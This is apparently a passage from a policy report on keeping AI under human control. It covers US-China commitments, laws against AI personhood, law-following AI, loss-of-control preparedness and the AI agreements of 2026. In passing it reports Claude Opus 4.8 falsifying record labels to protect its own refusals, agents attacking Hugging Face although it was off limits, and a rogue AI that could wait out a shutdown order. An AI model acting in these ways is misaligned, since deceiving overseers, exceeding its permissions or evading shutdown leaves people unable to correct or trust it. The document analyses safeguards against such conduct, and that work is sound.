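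Xi said China and the United States should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work, and Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained it.

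A rule that humans must be "involved" in major actions could require very little. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision, but can only trust the AI that wrote the list. A useful rule would give the officer enough time, a second source of information and the right to refuse without punishment. It would also have to define a "major" action, since a series of small actions could start a war.

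### Keeping AI out of office

Some legislatures have tried to settle AI's legal status in advance. Idaho passed a law against treating AI as a legal person in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

Laws against AI personhood rule out the most open forms of AI power, including citizenship and property rights, but they are easier to get around than they look. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under existing US company law, a person could set up a firm, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave. The program would then control a legal person without being one itself. An AI agent could also hold cryptocurrency without anyone's permission. A ban on AI personhood would also rule out the limited legal identity that might let courts fine AI agents that have no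 owner.

A ban on holding office has a similar gap. It would have prevented Albania from calling Diella a minister, but it would not stop a human minister from signing whatever a program recommended. A legislature could close more of this gap by requiring officials to give their own reasons for important decisions. Wisconsin's Supreme Court set a similar limit for judges, who may consult a risk score but not rely on it alone. Officials might then ask an AI to write their reasons, so someone would have to question them in person from time to time.

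### AI that obeys the law

Developers could also build limits into the AI itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be designed to refuse orders that break important laws, just as soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders. They are especially worried about "AI henchmen", agents that would do anything for their employer. If a government's agents all refused to help with a coup, a president attempting one would have to find human helpers or secretly train other systems.

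An AI agent that followed the law would leave more of the decision with people than one that relied on its own ethics. When Claude Opus 4.8 put false labels on records to protect refusals of mass surveillance, it acted on a moral judgement that no voter had approved. Legislatures, by contrast, make laws in public, and courts can interpret them.

But a leader who controls the legislature can change the law. In 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's approval. An AI that obeyed every formally valid law would have served him. An AI that decided for itself which laws were legitimate would avoid this, but it would be acting as a constitutional court. The least bad arrangement may be an AI that is allowed to refuse to take part but not to resist, deceive or replace anyone.

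Nor can developers yet be sure of building such an agent, since many of those that attacked Hugging Face knew it was off limits.

### Plans for losing control

If prevention fails, people will need to know who can switch off which systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement between governments and developers on the best warning signs. The report recommends a shared definition, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers, and containment measures that developers can use quickly. It also says governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents.

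OpenAI had weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. A threshold for stopping all such tests until a security team had investigated might have prevented it. Players in RAND's exercise faced the same problem at a later stage, because they did not know which systems they could shut down.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classifies losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. An AI government that lasted forever but kept people alive does not fit neatly into any of these categories, and Stix and colleagues leave out human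 disempowerment because it is so uncertain.

Nobody fully understands which abilities or tendencies make an AI dangerous, so one approach concentrates on things people can already control: where an organisation uses an AI, what tools it can reach and what it may do with them. The forty-state league's AI needed access to the grid but not to the payroll or the inspectors' drones, so the league could have withheld those. It could also have required human approval before the AI cut the power to irrigation pumps. The member governments could then still have paid staff and flown the drones after the vote to replace the AI.

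These limits would be useful even if the AI had no bad intentions. Stix and colleagues expect competition to push AI into more important jobs with broader permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a disaster. A simple malfunction could then set one off. They think people would have to prevent such a disaster indefinitely, with testing, monitoring and emergency plans that officials can easily carry out.

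Emergency plans raise the problem of strong authority again, because a president with the power to shut down data centres could use it against the opposition's. A government could make such an order lapse after three days unless a court or the legislature renewed it. But a rogue AI with copies elsewhere might wait for the order to lapse, so the court or legislature would need a way to meet without relying on the networks under attack.

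Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. This should help officials learn about rogue agents sooner, but it does not give them a way to stop agents abroad.

### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

The United States and China made some practical progress before Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in May to hold talks on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The channel could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, where each country might blame the other for an attack by rogue agents.

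American companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

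Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. As The Next Web reported, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

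A United Nations scientific panel on AI published its first preliminary report in July, and governments discussed it at a meeting in Geneva, according to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

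A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could obey the limit and still make its agents much better at long tasks through other kinds of training.

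| Agreement or proposal | Does it bind anyone? | AI that takes control | AI that refuses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese statements on human control | No published text | Partly, by keeping people in major military decisions | Hardly |
| US–China incident channel | A political promise | Hardly | Partly, by helping to identify an attacker |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | Indirectly, if auditors find misaligned systems | Indirectly, if companies improve their controls |
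| Paris Call | No | Indirectly, through testing | Partly, through shared alerts |
| Guterres's call for a framework | No, it is a request | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not yet | Yes, if companies kept to them | Partly, since existing agents could still go rogue |

None of these would give anyone the power to shut down another country's AI. They create no authority worth capturing, but a determined company or a rogue agent could ignore them.

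Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The incident channel and the outside audits could serve as a first stage. The next stage would be much harder because countries would have to let others inspect their chips. Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).
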